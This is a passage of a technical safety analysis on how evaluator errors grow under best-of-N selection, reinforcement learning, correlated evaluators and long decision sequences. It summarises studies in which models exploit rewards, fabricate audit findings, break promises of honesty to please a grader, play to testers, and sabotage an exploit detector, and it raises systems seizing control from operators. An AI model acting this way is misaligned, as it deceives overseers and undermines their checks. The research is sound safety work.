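A case with only two possible responses shows how little average accuracy helps. The reference policy gives a safe response with probability 1 − ε and an unsafe one with probability ε. (Here ε is a probability, not the margin.) The filter is exact on the safe response but gives the unsafe one a score of b, just enough to pass, when it should give 0. The reward model overrates the unsafe response by some small amount ξ, which is enough to rank it first. The root mean squared errors are then b√ε for the filter and ξ√ε for the reward model. Best-of-N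 returns the unsafe response whenever it appears among the draws, which happens with probability

1 − (1 − ε)^N.

With ε = 1/10,000, b = 0.95 and ξ = 0.1, the filter's root mean squared error is 0.0095 and the reward model's is 0.001. Both errors look small, yet 10,000 draws produce an unsafe choice 63% of the time, and 30,000 draws do so 95% of the time. If better training makes the unsafe response a hundred times rarer, both errors fall tenfold, and it takes a hundred times as many draws to reach the same failure rate. An unsafe choice is still nearly certain if the number of draws, N, is large enough, however small the errors are.

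Few developers draw 30,000 responses to one prompt, so this case matters mainly as a counterexample. It rules out any theorem that, for every N, infers the safety of the selected response from the two average errors alone.

### The same effect in language models

Wachi and colleagues also tested the effect on 714 prompts from three collections of harmful requests. They drew 256 responses to each prompt from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model, and filtered them with the safety model Llama Guard 3. They ranked the remaining responses with Beaver, the helpfulness model from the Safe RLHF project. The responses had no true safety labels, so they used the judgments of a separate classifier from the HarmBench benchmark instead.

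With Beaver as the reward model, the share of unsafe selections rose from 9.1% at N = 1 to 13.4% at N = 256. With another reward model, Skywork, and the same responses, filter decisions and safety labels, the share fell to 6.8%. An unsafe selection can occur because no safe response passed the filter, or because an unsafe response outscored every safe one.

| Reason for the unsafe selection | N = 1 | N = 256, Beaver | N = 256, Skywork |
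|---|---|---|---|
| No safe response passed | 9.1% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| An unsafe response outscored every safe one | – | 11.7% | 5.3% |
| Total (rounded separately) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 6.8% |

Drawing more responses made a safe alternative more likely, and at N = 256 one was almost always available. With Beaver, the ranking more than cancelled this gain. Only the reward model changed between the last two columns, so its ranking must explain the difference between them.

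The rise with Beaver is far smaller than in the toy problem, and it comes from prompts chosen to elicit harm. A second filter, ShieldGemma, showed the same pattern with a smaller overall increase. The experiment also counts a harmful response as safe if both Llama Guard and the HarmBench classifier pass it, so these figures exclude any errors the two share.

### Limiting the selection does not clean the pool

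If amplification is the problem, weaker selection should reduce it. Let κ be the contamination and C the coverage coefficient, here measured against the responses that pass the filter instead of all the reference policy's responses. Then

probability of an unsafe choice ≤ κ + √((C − 1)·κ·(1 − κ)).

The limit doesn't depend on N. The filter's average error also limits κ. Every unsafe response that passes scores at least b when it should score 0, so the filter's error on it is at least b. If the filter's root mean squared error is ε and a share q of all responses pass, then κ ≤ ε²/(b²·q). With ε = 0.05, b = 0.95 and q = 0.4, contamination κ is at most 0.7%. A selection rule with C = 4 could raise this to at most 15%.

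Wachi and colleagues tested such a rule, a version of Huang and colleagues' pessimistic algorithm that works on the responses that pass and caps their scores. With Beaver, it kept the unsafe rate closer to that of random selection than best-of-N did. But with Skywork, it returned unsafe responses 8.7% of the time at N = 256, compared with 6.8% for best-of-N.

Caution also reduced accuracy with the strongest evaluator in Huang and colleagues' tests. The likely reason is again that Skywork gives its highest scores mostly to safe responses, so strong selection removes unsafe ones that the filter missed. Developers who can't tell whether this holds for their own reward model may still prefer caution. Skywork's good result also covers only the values of N that the team tested. At a larger N, a few unsafe responses with extreme scores could still be the ones selected most often.

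### How training spreads an overrated behaviour

Best-of-N picks from a fixed distribution of responses, while training changes the distribution. Each update makes high-scoring outputs more likely, so a behaviour that the evaluator overrates can go from rare to common.

A formula from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, describes this process. In its simplest form, the average level of a trait changes in proportion to the covariance between the trait and the reward. If a share p of outputs have the trait, the covariance is

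p·(1 − p)·(average score with the trait − average score without it).

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the equation on a small simulated policy. The reward depended only on a hidden quality of each action, and the experimenters gave actions a trait that correlated with this quality. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative, closely matching the equation's prediction. If no action had the trait initially, it could not spread or decline.

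The difference between two outputs' scores is the difference in their true value plus the difference in the evaluator's errors. Suppose ordinary outputs are worth 0.6 and score 0.6, while an exploit is worth 0.2. An evaluator that overrates the exploit by 0.3 scores it 0.5, so training makes it rarer, but one that overrates it by 0.6 scores it 0.8, so training makes it more common. An error therefore does the most damage when it is larger than the gap in true value between the overrated output and ordinary ones.

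The next table is for the second exploit, which makes up one output in 10,000 before training. The strength of optimisation is β, and the policy is the one that a KL penalty with coefficient 1/β would produce. Its odds of producing an exploit are e^(0.2β) times the odds before training.

| β | Share of exploits | Average score | Average true value | Evaluator's root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
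| 0 | 0.01% | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.006 |
| 20 | 0.5% | 0.601 | 0.598 | 0.044 |
| 40 | 23% | 0.646 | 0.508 | 0.288 |
| 60 | 94% | 0.788 | 0.223 | 0.582 |

The evaluator is the same in every row, but its measured error grows almost a hundredfold because the policy produces more of the outputs that the evaluator gets wrong. Up to β = 20, the averages show little sign of this problem. At β = 40, almost a quarter of outputs are exploits, although the KL divergence from the reference policy is only about 1.6.

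A behaviour's frequency can also change dramatically during real training runs, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents the training of a language model. The behaviour's frequency before reinforcement learning helped to predict its frequency afterwards, and adding its advantage under the reward function improved the predictions. These are the same two quantities as in the covariance above. In a related test, a formula fitted to a single run predicted the reward gains in 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79. Such forecasts use the scores to predict which behaviours will spread, but someone still has to judge whether those behaviours are harmful.

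An exploit can also be common from the start. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) placed language models in small text-based grid worlds with a visible reward and a hidden safety score. In one of them, every model took a shortcut through a hazardous area whether or not a supervisor was present. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 on the visible reward and 13.4 on the hidden score, out of about 40 on each. The gap between the two scores widened when they trained smaller models on the visible reward. They attribute this to the models' initial competence, since a model that already knows a rewarding strategy settles on it before finding a safer one.

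Changing the form of the reward sometimes helps. *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) describes training a small language model to investigate other models for hidden behaviours. The model learned to fabricate alarming findings when the reward depended on how concerning they were, and to state conclusions it had not established when it was rewarded for identifying a planted behaviour. A reward based on comparing two investigations of the same target was more robust, although the researchers also had to include harmless targets to keep false alarms rare. Because the trained auditor is itself an evaluator, either exploit would have introduced errors into any safety claim that relied on its reports.

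### Systems that act on beliefs about the grader

The exploits described so far were particular behaviours that training happened to favour. A more serious possibility is that a system learns to work out what its grader rewards and then does that, which researchers call reward-seeking. Such a system could find evaluator errors in tasks it has never seen.

It is hard to detect, because a reward-seeking system and one that does what its developers intend behave alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. Their method has four steps:

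1. Write thousands of artificial documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the grader prefers one behaviour and another authority, such as the developer, prefers its opposite.
2. Write a matching set with the two preferences swapped.
3. Train one copy of the model on each set.
4. Give both copies the same tasks and compare how often they show the behaviour.

A model that follows its grader will behave differently in the two copies, each time in the direction the grader supposedly prefers. The team first checked the method on three models they had trained, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the developer. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which authority each model followed.

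They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised to be honest and could finish the work only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did so.

| Version of o3 | Documents: grader rewards finishing the task | Documents: grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
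| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The absolute rates need careful interpretation because the documents may have made honesty more salient in general, and in the early version both sets pushed the rate well below its starting level. The difference between the two copies is more informative because both were given documents about honesty. The tendency to side with the grader on coding style also rose during training across 14 programming evaluations. Preferences between other pairs of authorities changed comparatively little.

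The open model gpt-oss-120b shifted its behaviour towards the grader's supposed preference by 33 percentage points on average, and training it to exploit its tests increased the shift to 86 points.

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate this effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find it. This was one person's course project, so it doesn't refute the original result, but it suggests that reward-seeking depends on the model and how developers train it.

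More varied training may make reward-seeking more likely. Suppose a system trains on 1,000 tasks, each with its own shortcut. Learning one shortcut raises the score on one task, while learning to ask what the grader checks may raise it on all of them. *Physics of RL* models this idea mathematically. The model assumes that thinking about the grader gives an advantage on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. It also assumes that ordinary skills don't improve the reward-seeking strategy, which its author calls "probably pretty unrealistic". One commenter objected that if reward-seeking works only by drawing on ordinary skill at each task, developing that skill further may earn more reward.

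Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) gives a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on several training pipelines. It too predicts that, with the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across tasks.

Learning exploits can also change how a system treats its evaluators. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) told a language model about possible exploits, then trained it on real programming tasks they knew were exploitable. As the model learned the exploits, it also began to misbehave in unrelated tests. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting such exploits, it tried to weaken the detector 12% of the time.

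The researchers had supplied the information and chosen vulnerable tasks, so the 12% figure is not an estimate for ordinary training. They also found that telling the model during training that exploits were acceptable in this setting reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75–90%, even though the model still used exploits almost every time.

A margin measured before training is therefore even less likely to hold for a reward-seeking policy, which may find errors that did not appear in any test. If the policy also works on the evaluator's code, the evaluator may become less accurate.

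### When several evaluators share their errors

Adding evaluators seems an obvious remedy. If three evaluators each miss 1% of failures, and their misses are independent, all three miss a given failure with probability

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = one in a million.

Suppose that a tenth of each evaluator's misses are common to all three. Then at least 0.1% of all failures get past every evaluator, a thousand times more than if all their misses were independent. Adding a fourth evaluator with the same shared misses would barely change the result.

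Optimisation makes shared errors matter even more. If a policy trains against all three evaluators and an output must pass every one, only exploits that fool all three are rewarded.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities separately wrote 27 programs to the same specification, and the researchers ran each program on a million random inputs. The programs were reliable, failing on about 702 inputs on average. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as independence predicts. Some programmers had made the same mistake, and others had made different mistakes that caused failures on the same difficult inputs.

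The table gives failures per million inputs for sets of three programs, calculated from the published counts and averaged over all possible sets.

| Event | If failures were independent | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| A single program fails | 702 | 702 |
| At least two of three fail | 1.1 | 37 |
| All three fail | 0.00016 | 1.1 |

A majority vote among three programs fails about 19 times less often than a single program. If the programs' failures were independent, the vote would fail more than 600 times less often. All three programs fail together about 7,000 times more often than independence would imply.

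Language models share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On questions with four options, wrong answers picked at random would match only a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. Developers who choose the three most accurate judges from different companies may therefore get less variety in errors than they expect.

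Reward models trained on the same preferences can also share errors. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, combined several reward models into an ensemble and optimised language models against the combined score. In some ensembles the members differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning, while in others they also differed in the seed used for pretraining. Both kinds beat a single reward model, and the ensembles with different pretraining seeds resisted exploitation better. Neither kind prevented it, because on some features all the members made the same mistake. For example, they might all overrate answers formatted as lists. The reward models were small by current standards, but training on the same data remains a source of shared errors in larger ones.

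A formula shows how much averaging can achieve. If each of k reward models has errors with standard deviation σ, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, the average of their scores has an error with standard deviation

σ·√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

Averaging three models reduces the typical error to 58% of σ if their errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), but only to 82% if ρ = 0.5. At ρ = 0.5, adding more models cannot bring it below 71%. These figures describe the typical error, not the error on a particular exploit. If every model overrates an exploit by 0.85, the average overrates it by 0.85 too.

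Retraining the evaluator on the policy's latest outputs can add to the problem. Wang and colleagues argue that an evaluator and a policy that adapt to each other often converge on shared blind spots. For example, suppose the new labels come from the evaluator or a similar model. Training removes the exploits that the evaluator catches, so the new data contain mainly exploits it misses, and the labels mark those as good. Correcting these errors requires labels from a source that doesn't share them.

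The evaluators may be research studies. Suppose ten studies each report that a new AI system is safe, and each had a 20% chance of reporting this if the system were unsafe. If their errors were independent, the chance of all ten calling an unsafe system safe would be about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how such systems behave, and that theory has a 5% chance of being wrong in a way that hides the danger, the chance is at least 5%.

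This problem may grow as AI systems do more of the research. Copies of one model share weights and training data, so they are likely to make similar mistakes. Training for human approval also selects for research that looks right to reviewers, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be ones that reviewers overlook. Human researchers also share assumptions, but their backgrounds usually vary more.

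Extra evaluators still help. Combining programs written by different students reduced failures, as did combining reward models with different pretraining, and the improvement was larger when the reward models differed more. It seems reasonable to expect a greater benefit from combining evaluators of different kinds, such as a program that runs tests, a person who inspects the result and a model from another developer. The size of that benefit has to be measured, because multiplying the evaluators' separate miss rates doesn't give it.

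Testers can plant failures to measure how often evaluators miss the same ones. Suppose they plant 3,000 failures and each of three evaluators misses about 30. If the misses were independent, the chance of any failure getting past all three would be 0.3%. If all three share a tenth of their misses, about three failures will get past them. The test is therefore good at revealing this much overlap, but it covers only the kinds of failure that the testers thought to plant.

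### Testing the highest scores, and testing again after training

Testers can check whether errors coincide with high scores by comparing the error rate among the highest-scoring outputs with the average rate. In Wachi and colleagues' toy problem, 2.5% of the responses that pass the filter are unsafe. Among the 1% with the highest reward scores, the distributions imply that about 34% are unsafe, and among the top 0.1% nearly all are.

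The comparison needs few human labels. Testers could take 10,000 responses that pass the filter, rank them with the reward model and have people label the top 100. They would find about 34 unsafe responses, compared with two or three in a random sample of 100. A lower error rate at the top than on average would suggest that selection reduces risk at that depth.

Testers should check the evaluator on outputs that score as high as those the selection process will pick. Best-of-N usually returns an output from about the top 1/N of the score distribution. For N = 256, testers who want 100 labelled examples from that range need about 25,600 draws. Looking only at the top 10% would miss errors that begin to dominate at higher scores.

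For a trained policy, testers have to measure the error again on the policy's new outputs. The labels should come from people or evaluators that played no part in the training, since the policy has adapted to the ones that did. Repeating the measurement during training can also give early warning. In the earlier example with a KL penalty, the share of exploits rises from 0.01% to 0.5% by β = 20, a 55-fold increase in the odds. Another increase of the same size takes the share to 23%. Testers who noticed the first increase could stop training before the second, but they would need enough labels to notice it, since at a share of 0.5%, a sample of 300 outputs contains no exploits about 20% of the time.

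Reward-seeking can defeat this kind of test, because the system may behave well whenever it expects a grader to reward good behaviour. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models that recognised a test of reward-seeking and chose the answer they thought the testers wanted. To avoid this, their own method keeps the grader's preference out of the prompt. Testers could apply the method to the final system by training two copies to hold opposite beliefs about what the grader rewards. If the copies behave very differently, a low error rate in an ordinary test may hold only while the system believes that the grader rewards the right behaviour.

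## How bounds add up over many decisions

A system that makes millions of decisions can be unsafe even if each decision is almost certain to be harmless. To judge a guarantee for such a system, we need to know how the bound for one decision grows with the number of decisions. That depends on which error the proof assumes and on whether the system can recover from a mistake.

### The chance of at least one failure

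Suppose each decision fails with probability p, for instance because a safety filter passes a dangerous action. The probability of at least one failure in n decisions is then at most n·p. This limit, called the union bound, holds however the failures depend on each other. If they are independent, the exact probability is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The table is for a million decisions. The last column uses the rule of three.

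| p | Expected failures | Probability of at least one, if independent | Clean checks needed to establish p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 10 | 99.995% | 300,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 63% | 3 million |
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.1 | 9.5% | 30 million |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.01 | 1.0% | 300 million |

A filter that fails once in 100,000 decisions is nearly certain to fail at least once in a million decisions. Keeping the total risk over those million decisions to 1% requires a failure probability of p = 10⁻⁸ per decision. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence would take about 300 million checks with no failures, and at one minute per check, that is about 2,500 years of full-time work for one person.

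Testers could check whole runs instead. If they find no failure in 300 runs of a million decisions each, the risk per run is at most about 1%. This also takes 300 million checks, so it saves no labour, but it covers failures that appear only late in a run, after earlier decisions have led the system into an unfamiliar situation.

### Failures with a common cause

Failures often share a cause. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of having a flaw that makes it fail once in every 1,000 decisions, and it never fails without the flaw. Its average failure rate is 10⁻⁵, the same as in the first row above, but all the failures occur in the 1% of cases where the flaw is present.

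| Over a million decisions | Independent failures | Shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures | 10 | 10 |
| Probability of at least one | 99.995% | 1% |
| Expected failures, if there are any | 10 | 1,000 |

For irreversible harm, such as the release of a pathogen, the probability of at least one failure matters most, so the system with the shared flaw is much safer. For reversible harm that is equally hard to repair each time, the expected number of failures matters, and the two systems are equally bad. The system with the shared flaw is worse if people can't repair 1,000 failures at once.

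Clustering also gives operators a chance to intervene. If they notice the first failure and remove the flaw within the next 10,000 decisions, a flawed system fails about 11 times instead of 1,000, and the expected number of failures falls from 10 to about 0.1. Independent failures have no common flaw to remove. Intervention also requires time between the first failure and the rest, so it can't help if a million copies of the system each make one decision at the same moment.

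Developers seldom know how their system's failures depend on each other, and without that knowledge the union bound is the safe choice. Testing 3,000 decisions would reveal the flaw in this example 95% of the time, unless the flaw causes failures only under conditions the test didn't include.

### Errors in the reward for each step

Errors in scores accumulate too. Suppose an evaluator's error in each step's reward is at most ε in every situation. With a discount factor γ, the error in the return is at most

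ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ).

With ε = 0.01, the discounted error bound ε/(1 − γ) is 1 for γ = 0.99 and 10 for γ = 0.999. Without discounting, the error over T steps is at most εT. By the 2ε argument, choosing the policy with the highest estimated return can lose up to twice these amounts.

This growth is harmless if the stakes grow equally fast. Rewards between 0 and 1 can add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the error remains 1% of the largest possible return. The growth matters when the designers want to rule out a single event. If an accident adds 1 to the total penalty, an error of 1 in the estimate of that total is enough to hide an accident.

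### Why imitation errors can grow quadratically

The growth above is linear only because the evaluator's error is at most ε in every situation the policy reaches. An error rate measured in one set of situations gives a weaker guarantee. The standard example is imitation learning, in which a system learns to copy an expert's decisions. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that mistakes compound because the learned policy's actions affect which situations it reaches next.

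Suppose the loss at each step is between 0 and 1, and the policy disagrees with the expert at a rate ε in the situations that the expert reaches. Over T steps, the policy's total loss is then at most T²ε more than the expert's. The bound grows with T² because the policy can make its first mistake at any of the T steps, and that mistake can add loss at all the steps that follow. During those steps, the policy may be in situations the expert never reached, where its error rate could be anything.

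The growth can be this fast. Suppose a model should keep repeating a 0 or a 1, and does so by copying its own last output. At each step it copies wrongly with probability ε, and after a mistake its outputs stay wrong until it makes another. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) quotes a formula for the expected number of wrong outputs in a case like this. With ε = 1/10,000 and T = 1,000, the expected number is about 47. It would be 0.1 if the model received the correct previous symbol every time, as in training.

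### Corrective feedback

Ross and Bagnell proposed collecting expert advice in situations that the learner reaches. The follow-up paper with Gordon turned this into a simpler algorithm, DAgger (dataset aggregation):

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run the policy and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of them.
4. Add the answers to the data, retrain on everything, and return to step 2.

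If a policy's error rate is ε in the situations it reaches itself, its extra cost is at most u·T·ε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With u = 5 and the numbers above, this bound is 0.5, compared with 100 for T²ε.

The improvement depends on whether an expert could recover from the policy's mistakes. If a car drifts out of its lane, an expert can steer it back within a few steps, so u is small. If it goes over a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the bound is quadratic again. The expert must also label every situation the policy reaches during training, which takes a lot of the expert's time. Ross and colleagues prove that, after enough rounds, some policy in the sequence does nearly as well as the best single policy would have done on all the collected data, but this doesn't guarantee a small ε.

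### A correction to the quadratic rule

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that quadratic growth is not inherent in learning from recorded demonstrations, although researchers had widely thought it was for over a decade. The paper counts the runs that contain any error instead of counting errors at each step. If the policy departs from a deterministic expert anywhere in a share ρ of runs, its expected loss is at most R·ρ, where R is the range of the total reward, because the remaining runs are identical to the expert's. This share is the same on the expert's runs as on the policy's own, so a bound measured on the expert's runs holds unchanged on the policy's.

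They then show that a common training method keeps ρ small. It minimises the logarithmic loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the expert's action, which is also how developers train language models to predict text. With n demonstrations and a set of |Π| candidate policies that includes the expert's, the loss is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

8R·ln(2|Π|/δ)/n.

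With 10,000 demonstrations of 1,000 steps each, a reward of at most 1 per step, 2.4 million candidate policies and δ = 1%, the bound is 16 out of a possible 1,000. The older analysis has an additional factor of T and gives roughly 1,900, which is vacuous because it exceeds the maximum of 1,000.

This is consistent with the T²ε result, which takes the error rate per step as given. A rate of 1/10,000 over 1,000 steps could mean mistakes in 10% of runs, if each affected run has one initial mistake, or in 0.01% of runs, if those runs are wrong at every step. Testers who know only the rate per step must allow for the 10% case. The table compares the bounds for ε = 1/10,000 and T = 1,000.

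| What is known | Bound | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The error in each step's reward is at most ε in every situation | εT, on the error in the return | 0.1 |
| The policy disagrees with the expert at rate ε in the expert's situations | T²ε, on the extra cost | 100 |
| The policy disagrees at rate ε in its own situations, and one mistake costs at most u = 5 | uTε, on the extra cost | 0.5 |
| The policy departs from a deterministic expert in a share ρ of runs | Tρ, on the extra cost | 0.1 if ρ = 0.01%; 100 if ρ = 10% |

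Linear growth with recorded demonstrations also requires the policy to use the same parameters at every step, as a language model does. If it has separate parameters for each step, the number of candidate policies grows exponentially with the horizon, and the quadratic dependence returns. The quadratic dependence can also return if the expert acts randomly. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that longer horizons didn't increase the loss as a share of the total reward. They still expect that the instabilities practitioners report are real, and think existing theoretical assumptions are too coarse to explain them.

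### A 1% error at every step of an output

A language model makes many decisions within a single response, because it generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers can guide it with an evaluator that scores partial outputs. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows how small errors in these scores can distort the complete output.

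The aim in their setting is to generate outputs from a target distribution, which multiplies the reference policy's probability for each output by a weight based on its true reward. The true value of a partial output is the average weight it would receive if the reference policy completed it. With exact values, a forward sampler produces the target distribution by choosing each next step with probability proportional to the step's reference probability times the value of the extended output.

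In their main example, the reference policy writes strings of H letters, choosing a, b or c with equal probability. Any string containing a c is unacceptable, so the target is a random string of a's and b's. The evaluator is exact except that it overrates a partial string by a factor of 1 + ε whenever its last letter is a. The forward sampler then picks a with probability

(1 + ε)/(2 + ε) ≈ 1/2 + ε/4.

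For ε = 1%, this is 50.25% instead of 50%. Over H steps, the expected number of a's rises by about εH/4, while its standard deviation is about √H/2. The shift is therefore about ε√H/2 standard deviations. The next table converts this shift into the total variation distance, the largest difference in any event's probability between two distributions.

| Steps | Expected extra a's | Shift in standard deviations | Total variation distance |
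|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 2% |
| 10,000 | 25 | 0.5 | 20% |
| 1,000,000 | 2,500 | 5 | 99% |

The distortion is of order ε√H, so a 1% error matters after about 10,000 steps. The evaluator still correctly gives any string containing a c a value of 0, so none of these strings contains one. A guarantee that concerns only the forbidden letter would therefore still hold, but one that relies on the output staying close to the target distribution would not.

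In another example, the evaluator's only error is a one-step delay. The reference policy writes random 0s and 1s, and the reward is the share of 1s. The target policy writes a 1 about 73% of the time. The evaluator gives each partial string the correct value of the string without its last digit, so it scores both choices for the next digit equally. Its scores reflect that digit only one step later, when the forward sampler can no longer change it. The sampler therefore writes 1s only 50% of the time, as if it had no evaluator.

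These failures occur only when the evaluator's scores are inconsistent with each other. An evaluator is consistent if its score for each partial output equals the average of its scores for the possible extensions, weighted by the reference policy's probabilities. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that if a consistent evaluator is within a factor of 1 + ε of the truth, the total variation distance is at most √(2·ln(1 + ε)) for outputs of any length, which is 14% for ε = 1%. Testers can look for inconsistency without knowing any true values by comparing the evaluator's scores with each other. A consistent evaluator can still be wrong, so this test doesn't establish ε.

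### Backtracking

If the evaluator is inconsistent, the sampler can still avoid the growth in error by erasing some of its steps. Botta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, had tried a version of this that erases the last few tokens when the evaluator rejects a partial output. It improved accuracy in their experiments, but their theory covers only a perfect evaluator. Rohatgi and colleagues' algorithm, VGB, decides at random when to erase:

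1. Start with an empty output.
2. Give each possible next step a weight equal to its reference probability times the evaluator's score for the extended output.
3. Give the option of erasing the last step a weight equal to the evaluator's score for the current output.
4. With probability 1/2, do nothing. Otherwise, choose one of the options with probability proportional to its weight.
5. Repeat steps 2–4 a fixed number of times. Return the output if it is complete, and otherwise start again.

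The algorithm moves to an overrated partial output more often, but the high score also makes it more likely to erase that output's last step. In the long run these effects cancel, so errors in partial scores change how much time the algorithm spends on partial outputs but not the relative frequencies of complete outputs. Those frequencies depend only on the reference policy and the final scores.

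The main theorem assumes that the scores of complete outputs are exact and that every partial score is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value. The algorithm can then get as close to the target as developers like, whatever the output's length, but longer outputs take more computation. Producing a complete output of H steps takes on the order of H³ moves, or H² with a known refinement. For 10,000 steps, H² is 100 million, while the forward sampler needs 10,000.

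Assuming that the final scores are exact is a strong assumption, because designers can seldom measure the true objective. If the final scores are accurate only to within a factor of 1 + ε, each complete output's long-run probability is within a factor of (1 + ε)² of its target. For ε = 1%, the probability is off by at most about 2%, however long the output is. Backtracking therefore stops errors from accumulating but can't correct errors in the final scores.

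A worst-case margin on every partial output is also hard to establish. Botta and colleagues note that a real evaluator's accuracy probably depends on how unusual the partial output is. Rohatgi and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem for average errors, but the average is over the target distribution, from which developers can't yet sample. The theorem also has a weaker conclusion, which is that for most of the outputs that are likely under the target, the algorithm's probability is not too many times smaller than the target's. This helps with finding good outputs, but it doesn't limit how often the algorithm produces bad ones.

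A small average error over the reference policy's outputs isn't enough, although it would be easier to measure. Suppose the reference policy generates random strings of 40 binary digits. The target favours strings that start with 20 zeros, and puts at least half its probability on one of them, whose last 20 digits are secret. The evaluator is exact for the first 20 digits but contains no information about the secret. Since the reference policy starts with 20 zeros only about once in a million strings, the evaluator's average relative error is also about one in a million. Yet no algorithm that relies on this evaluator alone can find the secret except by luck. A similar proof shows that a small mean squared error, the measure Huang and colleagues used for selecting complete responses, isn't enough either.

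The experiments support the theory on a small scale. With trained evaluators on the three-letter task, backtracking stayed closer to the target than the forward sampler, and its advantage grew with length. When a small language model wrote test cases for Python functions, backtracking reduced the error in the distribution of test-case lengths from 92 to 70 and made little difference to the other two measures. An AI judge also rated sentences written with backtracking as more coherent when the letter "e" was banned. These sentences had 32 tokens, and the longest synthetic task had 50 steps, so the results don't show how well the method works over thousands of steps.

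### When losses simply add up

Backtracking works on a draft, which the system can revise before anyone acts on it. A system can't erase a step it has taken in the world, but people may be able to repair the damage and retrain the system. Christiano (2021), in *Low Stakes Alignment*, describes when this is enough. A situation is low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so people care only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain.

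Let Uₜ(y) be the expected total value if the system outputs y at decision t and behaves as intended at every later decision. The loss from decision t is Uₜ for the intended output minus Uₜ for the actual one. The total loss is exactly the sum of these losses, because each decision starts from the value that the previous one left, so the intermediate terms cancel. Ross and colleagues use the same cancellation to prove their uTε bound, where u is the loss from one mistake if the expert takes over afterwards.

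Christiano's goal is to keep the total loss over T decisions to the order of

ρ·k·√T,

where ρ is the most that any one decision can change the expected value, and k is the delay, in decisions, before the system has learned from new data. With ρ = 1 and k = 100, this is 100,000 over a million decisions, or 0.1 per decision. Over 100 million decisions it falls to 0.01 per decision. The system may behave badly whenever its inputs change, but it adapts, and the cost of adapting becomes small relative to the total.

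Mathematicians have proved this kind of bound for a standard training method, stochastic gradient descent, when the loss function is convex (roughly, bowl-shaped). The loss functions of neural networks aren't convex, but Christiano argues informally that a similar bound should hold relative to the best model that training can find.

The argument also assumes a perfect objective. If the evaluator's error is up to ε on each output, retraining can add a loss of up to 2ε per decision, which doesn't shrink with time. With ε = 0.05, this adds up to 100,000 over the first million decisions, as much as the loss from adapting. Over 100 million decisions it adds up to 10 million, ten times the loss from adapting over the same period. Retraining therefore solves the problem of changing inputs but not that of a wrong evaluator, which is why Christiano uses the low-stakes setting to study how to find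 a good objective.

A series of decisions can be unsafe even if the stakes of each one are low. Christiano describes a world whose institutions change only in tiny steps over thousands of days, where AI could still do enormous damage if people couldn't understand what each step was doing. One commenter on his post now considers the low-stakes problem largely solved in practice, though not proved, and points out that many AI risk scenarios involve abrupt, irreversible change.

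The argument doesn't hold for irreversible failures. If one decision can destroy everything of value, ρ is the total value at stake, and ρ·k·√T exceeds it from the start, so the bound is vacuous. Retraining can't undo the loss. The argument also fails if a system can corrupt its training data or take control from its operators within k decisions, because the system then prevents the correction the bound depends on.

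Most real systems make both irreversible and ordinary decisions, and separating them can greatly reduce the testing needed. Suppose only 100 of a million decisions are irreversible. Keeping the total risk from those 100 to 1% requires a failure rate of 10⁻⁴, which takes 30,000 checks without a failure, instead of the 300 million needed if the same limit covered all million decisions. The remaining decisions can rely on monitoring and retraining. But a person or another evaluator has to recognise the irreversible decisions in advance. If ordinary decisions fail 1% of the time, mistaking a single irreversible decision for an ordinary one doubles the total risk to about 2%.

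## Auditing guarantees from safe reinforcement learning

Safe reinforcement learning often treats safety as a limit on cost. In a constrained decision problem, a system receives a reward and a cost at every step. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward among those whose expected total cost is at most a limit d. With a discount factor γ, the constraint is

expected value of (c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …) ≤ d,

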